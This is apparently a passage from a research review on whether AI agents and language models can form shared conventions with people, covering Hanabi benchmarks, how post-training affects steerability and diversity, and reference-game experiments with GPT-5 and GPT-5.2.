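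Training on human data looks weak when the clone learns only from the published games. When the clone had learned from all the games, the same basic method scored 22.59 (last row of the table), more than off-belief learning and almost as much as the proxies. The proxies come from the same records, so the agent had in effect been trained for this exact test. With three players, the clone had only 1,221 published games to learn from, and its best response scored below other-play.

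Agents in the challenge must also predict people's moves. The clone predicted them best of all the entries but scored lowest with the proxies. The best response to a clone came second in two-player games, even though it predicted people's moves very badly. So a developer who wants a good partner can't choose one by how closely it imitates people. The clone imitates what people usually do, but after an unusual move it may have no useful example to follow.

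The weak score for Fictitious Co-Play suggests that a large pool of partners is not always enough. The researchers saved four versions of the agent from each of 36 training runs, which gave 144 partners. But partners trained by ordinary self-play in Hanabi have private codes that no person would use, and practice with 144 such codes may not help an agent with the human one. The result is weaker evidence about pools that developers design to include human conventions.

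The challenge hardly tests how an agent does with a regular partner, because the proxies can react to earlier moves within a game but don't learn from one game to the next. A person who played twenty games with the self-play agent might learn some of its conventions and do better than the first score suggests. A high score also wouldn't guarantee that people liked the agent, as Siu and colleagues found with other-play.

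### Language models in Hanabi

DeepSeek-R1, a language model without special training for Hanabi, did poorly in two-player games, losing all its lives in at least half of them. A written description of the human conventions nearly doubled its average score, from 5.43 to 9.91. With three players, it scored higher than every method that followed the limit on human data, whether or not it had the description. Each version played only 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other methods.

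*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi in teams of two to five. The best reasoning models averaged about 15 to 18 points, while experienced people score about 18 to 23. Teams kept their points when they ran out of lives, so the scores are not comparable with those from AH2AC2. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

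Ramesh and colleagues also tested teams that mixed different models. In a version where the models had to keep track of the game themselves, teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one or more copies of o4-mini scored in between, without the sharp drop typical of self-play agents. Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because it comes from one pair of models. If the pattern holds, it is probably because language models learned about the game from similar human writing and so share more conventions. None of these games included a human player.

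### Whether the proxies stand for people

Testing agents with a human proxy can rank them wrongly. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues collected published Overcooked results and converted the scores to rounds of equal length. Their own agent and Fictitious Co-Play both scored 157 with a human proxy, but with real people their agent scored 165 and Fictitious Co-Play scored 119. Across the six methods tested with both, the correlation between proxy and human scores is about 0.75. Proxy scores were therefore useful for telling good methods from bad, but less useful for choosing between the best ones. The results come from different laboratories with different proxies and participants, which may explain some of the disagreement.

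The Hanabi proxies are also limited because they learned only from games played by people who followed the H-Group conventions. People who play Hanabi with their family may not know any of these conventions. Some determine which card a hint is mainly about when it points out several. Others determine which card a player will discard next, so that a partner knows when to save it with a hint.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how much such players rely on conventions. Whenever someone plays a card, their program works out the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. It then compares this with what happened:

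convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

Suppose a player plays ten cards, each with a 40% chance of failing given only the literal information. If only one fails, the gap between the expected and actual failure rates is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. The player must have had extra information, most likely from conventions. A small gap can also arise without conventions, because a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards makes those cards safer than the literal calculation assumes.

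In 425 games played by 155 people on hanab.live, the gap was 26.16 points. For off-belief agents, it rose from 1.57 at level 1, which takes hints literally, to 21.68 at level 5. People had a larger gap than the level 5 agents even though they scored lower, averaging 18.52 points per game against the agents' 24.16. The pattern was nearly the same in the published AH2AC2 games, where the gap was 27.62.

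Pairs of near-strangers already had a gap of 22.1 points. These players seem to have arrived with most of their shorthand, whereas pairs in the tangram experiments had to build theirs together. Working well with the proxies therefore shows that an agent fits a widely taught system, but not that it could learn a particular person's habits.

### Conventions that people and agents share

The comparison also suggests why off-belief learning did so well in the challenge. The level 5 agent never saw a human game, but like people, it treats a colour hint as a sign that the card is playable. When a partner hints at a card's colour and the player plays it at once, the gap is 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for the agent. This convention accounts for three quarters of the agent's total gap.

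The populations differ most when a hint points to a card that it doesn't touch. In what H-Group players call a finesse, a player hints at one card to get the partner to play another, and the conventions specify that other card's position in the hand. After colour hints, people made 193 such plays with cards they had received no hint about. Based on the literal information alone, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did.

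For all plays directly after a colour hint about another card, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5. After rank hints about another card, it was 41.1 and 10.3. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to develop this convention. The method interprets each hint as if a fixed earlier policy had given it, and that policy never uses a hint to refer to another card.

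Such plays are only about 4% of the human total, so they explain less of the overall difference than it might seem from these figures. Weighted by how often the situation arises, the gaps contribute about 2.2 points for people and 0.1 for level 5. The difference between these contributions is nearly half of the overall 4.5-point difference. The rest comes from smaller differences in more common situations, such as cards a player holds for a turn or more after a hint.

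Agents can have a large gap yet lose few points without the convention. When the researchers stopped level 5 agents from making the plays that contributed most to their gap, the score fell by only 0.39 points. Blocking equally frequent plays at random lowered it by 0.27. The agents often played the same cards a turn later, so the hint still worked. Blocking the eight most important kinds of play together lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of the eight separate losses. The researchers couldn't test finesses this way because the agents hardly ever make them.

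### What a clone keeps

If a clone doesn't reproduce the finesse, a proxy built from it may not test an agent on the convention that most distinguishes these players. Fukushima and Puphal trained one clone on 1,700 of the published human games and another, for comparison, on a similar number of games by level 5 agents. Neither clone could play sensibly with a copy of itself, so they paired each with a level 5 agent and measured only the clone's moves.

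| Situation | Gap for people | Gap for their clone |
|---|---|---|
| Plays at once after a colour hint about another card | 61.3 | −5.7 |
| Plays at once after a rank hint about another card | 41.1 | −8.1 |
| Plays the newest card without any hint about it | 48.8 | −32.0 |
| Plays an older card without any hint about it | 43.2 | −17.6 |

A negative gap means the plays failed more often than the literal information predicts. When the clone played its newest card without a hint about it, the play failed 95.5% of the time. But it had learned the common convention well. When it played its newest card immediately after a colour hint about that card, the gap was 59.9 points, slightly above level 5's 56.8. The clone of level 5 kept most of its source's pattern, so the training method was not at fault. The researchers conclude that what a clone loses depends on how rare the situation is in its data.

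The choice of partner weakens this conclusion. Level 5 agents don't use finesses, so even a perfect imitation of an H-Group player could mistake an ordinary hint for a finesse and play the wrong card. The comparison clone wouldn't make this mistake, because it learned from agents without the convention. The negative figures may therefore reflect a clash of conventions as well as a loss in cloning. Pairing the H-Group clone with an H-Group player would separate the two explanations.

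The experiment also didn't include the actual AH2AC2 proxies, which learned from far more games. More data helped the clones of level 5 preserve their source's conventions. But the published checks on the proxies mostly average over all moves, so they could miss the loss of a habit that appears in only a few percent of plays. Dizdarević and colleagues describe direct play with people as the ultimate test of the proxies and leave it for future work.

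The off-belief agent's score of 21.04 could therefore overstate how well it would do with experienced H-Group players, if they use finesses that the proxies have lost. For people who know no conventions, the closest evidence comes from pairing different levels of off-belief learning. When a level 5 agent played with a level 1 agent, which took every hint literally, the level 5 agent still treated colour hints as signals to play. Of those plays, 13.3% failed, compared with about 1% when it played with a copy of itself. The pair averaged 19.33 points, while two level 1 agents averaged 21.09.

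## Whether post-training weakens a language model's ability to follow other conventions

Post-training can greatly narrow a language model's default behaviour, but researchers disagree about whether it also weakens the model's ability to behave differently when a partner needs it to. Most of the evidence concerns values, opinions and conversational styles rather than conventions.

### Training models towards one side of a value

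Dierking and colleagues tested this directly with 2,953 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each dilemma has two answers, which match opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. The trip dilemma, for example, contrasts a wish for structure with comfort with uncertainty. For each training setting, the researchers trained twelve copies of a model, one towards each end of each dimension. They set aside every question about work or family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

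Dierking and colleagues compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a chosen answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second program learns from preferences to score answers, and the model is trained to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a scoring program. The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also applied RLHF to Llama and DPO to GPT-4.1 mini.

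The table shows the results of supervised fine-tuning for Llama. The last column shows a later repair called recognition tuning. Another language model rated the free-form answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced.

| Llama-3.1 on held-out questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side's answer by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
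| Follows the instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which answer matches each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form answers: default lean towards the trained side | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form answers: agreement with the side the prompt asks for | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

One-sided training almost eliminated steerability in the multiple-choice test. Steerability fell to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps. It also fell to about 1% on questions about work and family, topics that never came up in training, so the models had learned to favour a value and not just particular answers.

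The loss was much smaller when Llama answered in its own words. When the prompt asked for the side Llama had been trained against, the rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the model still argued for that side on average, but less strongly. A user who asked for an argument would therefore notice the loss less than one who asked the model to choose between two options.

Models with a narrow default sometimes remained steerable. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini picked the trained side almost every time, however strong the penalty for moving away from the original model. Its steerability stayed above 80% under the strongest penalty but dropped below 25% under the weakest. A stronger penalty would have given a developer nearly the same default with much less loss of steerability.

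The RLHF results are less clear. In the multiple-choice test, steerability fell faster when the penalty was weaker (a larger β). In free-form answers, the pattern was roughly the opposite, with final ratings of 4.31 at a β of 10 and 5.38 at a β of 1,000. The models trained at a β of 10 also assigned a total probability of only 13% to the two answer letters, so training may have damaged their ability to answer multiple-choice questions at all, as well as their ability to take another side.

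### Whether the model cannot or will not follow

A model may ignore an instruction because it can't identify the answer the instruction calls for, or it may identify that answer and still give the other one. To tell these apart, Dierking and colleagues described one side and asked the model which of the two answers expressed it. Recognition fell at about the same rate as steerability, and it also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. They conclude that refusal explains only a small share of the loss of steerability.

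The recognition score may exaggerate how much the model forgot. A question counts as correct only if the model matches both descriptions to the right answers. A model that guessed separately for each description would score 25%, while one that always named the same answer for both would score zero. Llama's 11% is below the guessing rate, which suggests that it often gave the same answer for both descriptions. It may have learned to name the trained side's answer to any question of this form, even if it could still tell the sides apart.

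Dierking and colleagues then trained the same Llama models on recognition questions alone, with the correct answers for both sides. Recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% after a small number of steps, including on the held-out topics. Ten of the twelve copies still gave the trained side's answer by default on at least 92% of questions, but one of the other two fell to 35%. Developers could apparently restore steerability while keeping most of the default they had trained.

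The repair is weaker evidence that steering depends on recognition. The prompts for the two tasks are worded alike, so the model may have transferred its practice directly from one to the other. Before any training, Llama followed both instructions on 88% of questions but recognised both answers on only 76%, so it could sometimes follow an instruction without passing the recognition test.

A second experiment, which further distinguishes the two abilities, used survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats disagree with most very conservative Republicans. Training the model towards one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Recognition tuning then raised steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%, both well above the original model's scores, so it must have taught the model something new as well as restoring what it had lost.

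Dierking and colleagues ran each setting only once. Their multiple-choice test also compares the probabilities of the letters A and B. After recognition tuning, seven of the twelve copies assigned A and B a total probability below 20%. The other five assigned them at least 50%, and their average steerability was 95%, the same as the average for all twelve.

A larger limitation is that the prompts told the model which value to follow, while human partners often leave their conventions unstated. A model that fails to follow a value even when told which one will probably also struggle to infer a convention from behaviour.

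### Learning a person's habits from examples

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to how people learn each other's conventions. They gave models a task description and some examples from one source, such as one person's answers to survey questions, and measured how well the models predicted the next answer. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

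Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of the improvements were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches. On tests of general ability, also with examples in the prompt, accuracy fell in only 2 of 24 comparisons and rose in 8. The post-trained models could still use examples to work out a familiar task, but were worse at using them to predict what a particular source would do.

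Post-training often reduced accuracy only slightly. In predicting answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%. Its confidence changed much more, and after post-training it was usually sure of one answer, which was often wrong. Sorensen and colleagues also measured the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. The loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which corresponds to a typical probability of 22% before post-training and less than 2% after it.

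One of their proposed explanations is that the model has very strong expectations, which a few examples can't override. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a model trained with a weak penalty needed 46 examples of a partner's convention before it switched.

To fix the problem, Sorensen and colleagues trained base models on about 39,000 sequences, many of which contained one person's answers in random order. They scored the models only on their predictions of the answers, so the models could improve on later answers by learning from earlier ones. On new multiple-choice tasks, these models matched the base models' accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in 3 and did worse in 2.

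The method also worked on models that had already been through ordinary post-training. On a scale where the standard version of the method has a loss of 1, it reduced their loss on multiple-choice tasks from 2.62 to 1.08, slightly lower than the base models' 1.19. However, models trained with the method generally do worse on standard tests of ability than ordinary post-trained models. Developers don't yet know how to get both advantages in full.

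DPO, the method that weakened steerability in GPT-4.1 mini, can strengthen the related ability to use information in the prompt when the training pairs reward it. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports that DPO greatly increased five models' reliance on such information, almost to the maximum on questions like those in training. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to this behaviour before training, and it was closely aligned with the corresponding pattern afterwards, so DPO seems to have strengthened an ability the models already had.

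### Predicting people in repeated games

Coordinating with people also requires predicting what they will do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained, "aligned" version, predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In one, the persuasion game, a seller describes a product whose quality may be known only to the seller, and a buyer decides each round whether to trust the description.

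For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and history of the game, then recorded the probability it assigned to each choice. The winner in each pair was the model whose probabilities correlated better with people's choices. The table leaves out pairs in which either model assigned too little probability to the available choices, or in which both models predicted people's choices poorly.

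| What the models predicted | Pairs in which the base model won | Pairs in which the aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Simple two-choice games, repeated for ten rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Simple two-choice games, played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 to 22 in the four repeated games, while aligned models won by about four to one in games played once. The same reversal occurred within games. In the first round of bargaining, the aligned model won in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model won 82 to 4.

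Shapira and colleagues attribute this to what post-training rewards. Human raters approve of fair and cooperative behaviour, and people come fairly close to textbook behaviour when they choose only once. Over several rounds, people also bluff, retaliate and respond to how the other player has treated them. Conventions also develop over repeated rounds, so a model that predicts people less accurately as the history grows could have trouble with them.

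But these results measure how well the models predict people's choices, not how well they play with people. A model could predict that a person will retaliate and still choose to cooperate, and a base model that predicts people well may be a very poor conversation partner. The game closest to a convention is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. The researchers combined its results with those for the prisoner's dilemma, so the score of 81 to 13 doesn't show how well the models predicted coordination alone. In addition, the people in the repeated games were playing against language models, although the researchers either hid this or told them only that it was possible.

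Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training preserves what the base model knew and changes only which behaviour the model expresses. Their evidence is that aligned models win in some settings, which rules out general damage from training. But a model could get better at one-off choices and still lose some of what it knew about long games.

Prompts didn't restore that knowledge. When the researchers told the models to predict what a human would do, the base models still won 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation. Telling the models to answer as a selfish or emotional player also made little difference.

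### Where variety disappears in training

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used the Olmo 3 models, whose developers have published a copy from each stage of training. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored.

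| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

Think's first training stage used about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two other models. Instruct started from the end of that stage and then learned from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Broader data can thus undo some of the narrowing after it has happened. DPO then removed much of this gain, leaving Instruct about as narrow as Think. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think.

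Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement with only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop remained on one programming test, so nearly all the narrowing there came from the removal of wrong programs. On a test of following detailed instructions, 83% of the drop remained.

Karouzos and colleagues also found evidence that post-training narrows answers less than it appears to. On questions about contested values, the meanings of Think's answers became 78% less varied, but a program that checked whether pairs of answers contradicted each other found more contradiction than agreement. They write that the post-trained models "still make logically distinct claims", but can't tell whether Think was expressing different points of view or just being inconsistent. The evidence is weaker for Instruct, whose answers mostly stopped contradicting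 each other.

The study measured default behaviour, because none of its prompts asked for a particular point of view. Turning off Think's written reasoning didn't restore its variety, but asking for another perspective might have. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this with prompts for stories. Post-trained models wrote more varied stories when asked to brainstorm first or to write several different stories at once, but these were still less varied than the base models' stories. The gap also grew with model size, because larger base models wrote more varied stories and larger post-trained models mostly wrote less varied ones.

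Springer and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model both how to write a good answer and which topics or ideas to write about. They separate the two by adding a short label, listing features such as the topic and the people mentioned, to each document in the initial training. During post-training, the model learns to write good answers that fit a given label, but the training doesn't adjust how it chooses labels. When it later answers a prompt, it first picks a label from the wide range it learned during initial training. In the story test, this closed about 85% of the gap with the base model. Developers can't use the method to repair an existing model, though, because it changes the initial training.

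### Preference tuning and questions to the user

A model with its own habits can still avoid misunderstandings by checking what its partner means. In the tangram experiments, matchers asked for more detail on about a third of the figures in the first round. Linguists call such moves grounding acts, which include clarifying questions, follow-up questions and signs of understanding such as "I see".

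*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) used real conversations in which one person taught, persuaded or supported another. At each of that person's turns, a language model wrote its own reply to the conversation so far. On average, the model's replies were 77.5% less likely than the person's to contain a grounding act, such as a follow-up or clarifying question. In the emotional-support conversations, the supporters asked follow-up questions in 28% of their turns, compared with 11% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 never asked a clarifying question in these conversations, though the supporters rarely did either (3%).

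To find the cause, the researchers trained an open model in stages and checked how often it used grounding acts at the same moments as people. More supervised fine-tuning made no difference, but more DPO lowered agreement for all three kinds of act. The final DPO model produced phrases like "I see" more often than before, but less often at the points where people did.

The preference data seem to have discouraged questions. In the DPO dataset, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that people who judge a single reply favour one that answers the request immediately. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask questions when needed raised its follow-up rate to 42%, well above the human rate, but did not much improve the timing of its follow-ups.

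Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, then studied logs of real conversations with chatbots. They report that the chatbots asked for clarification a third as often as their users did, and follow-up questions about a sixteenth as often. The clarification gap is misleading because it compares assistants with users. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and chatbots in 2%, but human assistants in a separate dataset also did so in only 2%. The gap in follow-up questions is more convincing, because people who used a human assistant asked only 1.7 times as many as the assistant did.

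Later work shows that reinforcement learning can produce models that ask questions if the reward is changed. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how a conversation might continue and rewards a reply for its effect on later turns, so a clarifying question can earn a high reward even though it delays the answer. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards models for choosing when to ask and what to ask. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) rewards questions that bring out information missing from the conversation, and human annotators favoured the resulting questions by 42%.

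Some models may also have a sense of how users react that doesn't show in their usual answers. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, had 11 models write the user's next message after an answer, and checked whether it responded to what the answer said. On a set of school maths problems, none of Qwen3.5-27B's messages did when it always chose the most likely next word, but 22% did when it chose words at random according to their probabilities. Only 0.1% of gpt-oss-120b's messages did, even with random choice.

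Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that the skill is hidden in some models and missing in others. But they didn't test the models' base versions, so the result doesn't show that post-training hid the skill. They also trained a small model with the *CollabLLM* method, which rewarded only the model's answers, and the model became better at writing the user's side of the conversation too.

### Whether the ability is lost or hidden

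Post-training probably does not usually destroy a model's ability to behave in other ways, because quick repairs can recover much of it. Llama regained its steerability after brief practice on a related task, and even before that it could argue for the opposing side in its own words. Sorensen and colleagues restored much of the ability to learn from examples in post-trained models.

The models may have learned the ability again during these repairs, so the repairs don't prove that it was there all along. Researchers could test this by also training a model that never had the ability and comparing how many examples each model needs to learn it. If the post-trained model needed far fewer, it had probably kept some of what it knew.

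Whether more training could restore a model's ability to follow other conventions hardly matters to users, because they can change the prompt but can't retrain the model. Shapira and colleagues and Springer and colleagues each tried different prompts, and the post-trained models still did worse than base models.

The evidence best fits the view that one-sided training data cause most of the loss. DPO made models worse at taking another side when every training pair favoured the same side, and better at using the prompt when the pairs rewarded that. If one-sided data are the main cause, developers can avoid much of the loss by training on more varied examples, though the result depends on how they mix them.

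### Why mixing preferences is not enough

Dierking and colleagues also trained Llama with RLHF on preferences from simulated groups with varying levels of disagreement. With a very weak penalty (a β of 1,000), the model trained on unanimous preferences took the favoured side by default on 92% of questions, compared with 93% when a quarter of the preferences went the other way. The scoring program had learned the majority's view and applied it to nearly every question, so the minority's preferences had almost no effect. Even with a 55 to 45 split, the model took the majority's side 70% of the time.

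The data recorded which answer won each comparison but not what kind of person preferred it, so a model trained on it can't learn when to take the minority's side. Recognition tuning and the method of Sorensen and colleagues add that information, as either a description of the side or earlier answers by the same person. A developer who wants a model to adapt to different conventions should probably do the same, and train it on conversations in which the right behaviour depends on what the partner has already said.

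Another approach is to set how often the model should take each side. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty to reward training that grows as the model's mix of perspectives moves away from a target q. They prove that the best policy then takes side s with probability

p(s) ∝ p₀(s)^(1 − α) × q(s)^α, where α = β/(β + η).

Here p₀(s) is how often a model given ordinary reward training would take that side, and a smaller η means a stronger penalty for missing the target. In the earlier example, where β is 50, ordinary training gives odds of 148 to 1. If the target is an even split and η is 10, α is 5/6 and the odds fall to 148^(1/6), or about 2.3 to 1. The less rewarded side then appears in about 30% of answers instead of fewer than 1%.

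In two preliminary tests, a practical version of this method moved a model's default mix closer to the target on one cultural dimension and still raised its reward on another. Dierking and colleagues have not yet tested whether this version preserves the model's steerability.

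## Whether people and language models can settle on shared conventions

A language model whose habits differ from a person's could still become a good partner if their habits became more alike with practice. Pairs of people do this within a few rounds of a reference game. In similar games with recent models, mixed pairs of a person and a model have improved too little to catch up with human pairs, and some have got worse. Mixed pairs do better when the task leaves less room for different interpretations, or when the model has trained for it.

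### Fifty rounds with GPT-5

In October 2025, Jones and colleagues had 109 students play a tangram game online, either with another student or with OpenAI's GPT-5, which can process pictures as well as text. Each pair played five blocks of ten rounds, and the same ten figures were each the target once per block. The players swapped the roles of director and matcher every round. After each round, both saw which figure the matcher had chosen and which was correct.

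GPT-5 received the same instructions as the students, plus rules for formatting its answers. The researchers didn't tell the students whether their partner was human. They also had copies of GPT-5 play with each other.

| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, last block | Descriptions based on an analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 | 68% |
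| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 | 24% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 | 5% |

Mixed pairs improved with practice, but slowly. Between the first block and the last, human pairs cut their errors by 63% and GPT-5 pairs by 98%, while mixed pairs cut theirs by only about 35%. In the last block, mixed pairs were still less accurate than human pairs had been in the first.

People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, as in "the ice skater", while GPT-5 tended to list the shapes that made up each figure. Copies of GPT-5 hardly shortened these lists, which averaged 58 words in the first block and 56 in the last.

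Jones and colleagues also measured how much wording carried over from one description of a figure to the next. They divided the number of words the two descriptions shared by the total number of distinct words across the two. Human and mixed pairs both began at about 0.23, but human pairs reached 0.43 and mixed pairs only 0.30. Pairs of GPT-5 copies ended at about twice the level of human pairs.

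Pairs usually reused more of their earlier wording if it had worked. The exception was when GPT-5 described a figure to a person, where success made no significant difference. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other, which may have made it harder to settle on a short name.

### A prompt for humanlike style

GPT-5's style might have been the whole problem, so Jones and colleagues wrote a new prompt with instructions to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. A description might begin as "leaping dancer" followed by a list of the figure's parts, and later become just "leaping dancer". In a second experiment with 142 people, 39 played with GPT-5 under the original prompt, 39 played with it under the new prompt, and 64 played with each other.

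With the new prompt, mixed pairs wrote about as briefly as human pairs, and about half their descriptions were analogies. GPT-5 also began to reuse wording that had worked. The mixed pairs were slightly more accurate than under the original prompt (p = 0.04), but they were still far less accurate than human pairs and carried over less wording from block to block.

The new prompt helped GPT-5 pass as human more than it improved its accuracy. Of the people who played with GPT-5 under the new prompt, 59% thought it was human, compared with 12% under the original prompt. Among people who played with a real human, 84% thought their partner was human. Someone who thinks the model is human may not think to describe things differently for it.

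### Why the failure looks like a mismatch

GPT-5 was able to form conventions with copies of itself. Their accuracy rose from 56% in the first block to 86% in the second, so they must have used what happened in the first. People also did well with each other. Trouble arose only when people played with GPT-5, much as self-play agents score well with their own copies and badly with agents from other runs.

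Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need a shared way of interpreting what they see. The name "leaping dancer" works only if both players see a dancer in the same figure. Two copies of GPT-5 have had the same training, so they probably see similar things. This would explain why copies playing together under the new prompt were both brief and very accurate, while people paired with GPT-5 under that prompt were not. However, the researchers had refined the prompt using games between copies, so the result may somewhat overstate how well copies do together.

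Another possibility is that GPT-5 needs less skill to succeed with a copy of itself than with a person. It can look back at the exact text of earlier rounds, and the feedback shows which figure each description referred to. If its copy repeats nearly the same 56 words, the matcher only has to find them in that text. A person might say "the skater" in one block and "the one on ice" in the next, and the matcher can't look up the new phrase. If so, GPT-5 is good at remembering a convention but poor at following one that is still changing. The two experiments can't separate these explanations, and both may be partly right.

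Some models don't coordinate well even with copies of themselves. *TRACE* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhao and Conwell (2025) in which human pairs rose from 78% to 96% accuracy over six rounds of a tangram game. Pairs of models (GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) showed no comparable conventions.

### GPT-5.2 and the baskets

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, tested GPT-5.2 on a game that closely followed Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's original, but replaced the tangrams with photographs of 12 baskets, which have no obvious names. The players also communicated by text, the matcher saw several extra baskets, and there were only four rounds.

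| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Average change in accuracy per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | −15.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | −5.3 |

Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and then fell sharply. Some of these people asked clarifying questions at first but seemed to give up when the answers didn't help. When the person described the baskets, accuracy was low from the start, and the pair exchanged far more words than any other kind of pair. GPT-5.2 asked for confirmation whether or not there was any doubt, and sometimes brought back words from earlier rounds that the person had dropped.

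Much of the collapse had little to do with conventions. After the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which would mislead any partner. It also added new details to descriptions that had already worked.

The set-up may have made these errors more likely. Zeng and colleagues turned GPT-5.2's reasoning off so that it would reply quickly. In a few extra games between copies with reasoning on, accuracy stayed between 83% and 100% and didn't steadily decline. GPT-5.2 also kept the text of earlier rounds but not the pictures, so unlike a person, who could remember both, it could read an old description without seeing which basket it referred to.

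The researchers also paired GPT-5.2 with other companies' models. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50% by the fourth round, whichever model was the director. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy never rose above 63%. Each combination played at most two games, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a model can have as much trouble with a different model as with a person, as the mismatch explanation would predict.

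### Being concise without being told how

The two teams seemed to disagree about whether models can shorten their descriptions. Members of both then ran a joint experiment, reported in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). Copies of GPT-5.2 and of the newer GPT-5.5 played 40 five-round games with the baskets. This time, the models could see the pictures from earlier rounds as well as the text.

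In half the games, the prompt gave the general principle of being informative but concise. GPT-5.2 pairs used about 1,251 words a round and GPT-5.5 pairs 710, and these counts fell only modestly over the game. In the other half, the prompt told the director to keep track of its descriptions and shorten them every round. This cut word counts by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5.

The GPT-5.5 pairs became much like human pairs. They shortened their names for the 12 baskets from about 4.9 words each to 2.7, using names such as "bunny red eye", and their final accuracy was 97.5%. GPT-5.2 also shortened its descriptions, but some, such as "dark round basket", could fit several baskets, and its final accuracy was 92.5%.

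Accuracy was high under both prompts, so some detail of the first set-up, such as the missing pictures, probably caused the earlier decline between copies. But neither model used fewer words as its successes accumulated unless the prompt told it to. People do this without being told, perhaps because every word takes effort to write. Jones and colleagues point out that a model doesn't have to make that effort.

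The prompts also differed in other ways, including the format of the model's answers, so the instruction to be brief may not explain the whole difference. Two copies of the model may also accept a short name that would confuse a partner with a different view of the basket. Zeng and colleagues warn that brevity can even be harmful between partners whose views differ, and their joint experiment included no people.

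### Shared wording without shared history

Two copies of a model might use the same words because they have adapted to each other or because they would have chosen those words anyway. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, separated these possibilities by comparing real pairs with artificial ones. Each artificial pair combined rounds from two games in which different players described the same figure at about the same stage, so both players had experience with the figure but not with each other. If people's shared wording comes from their history together, it should mostly disappear in the artificial pairs.

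In recorded games between 42 human pairs, about one turn in five contained wording that the partners shared, while artificial pairs had very little shared wording. With 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies, shared wording appeared in about 98% of turns in both the real and the artificial pairs.

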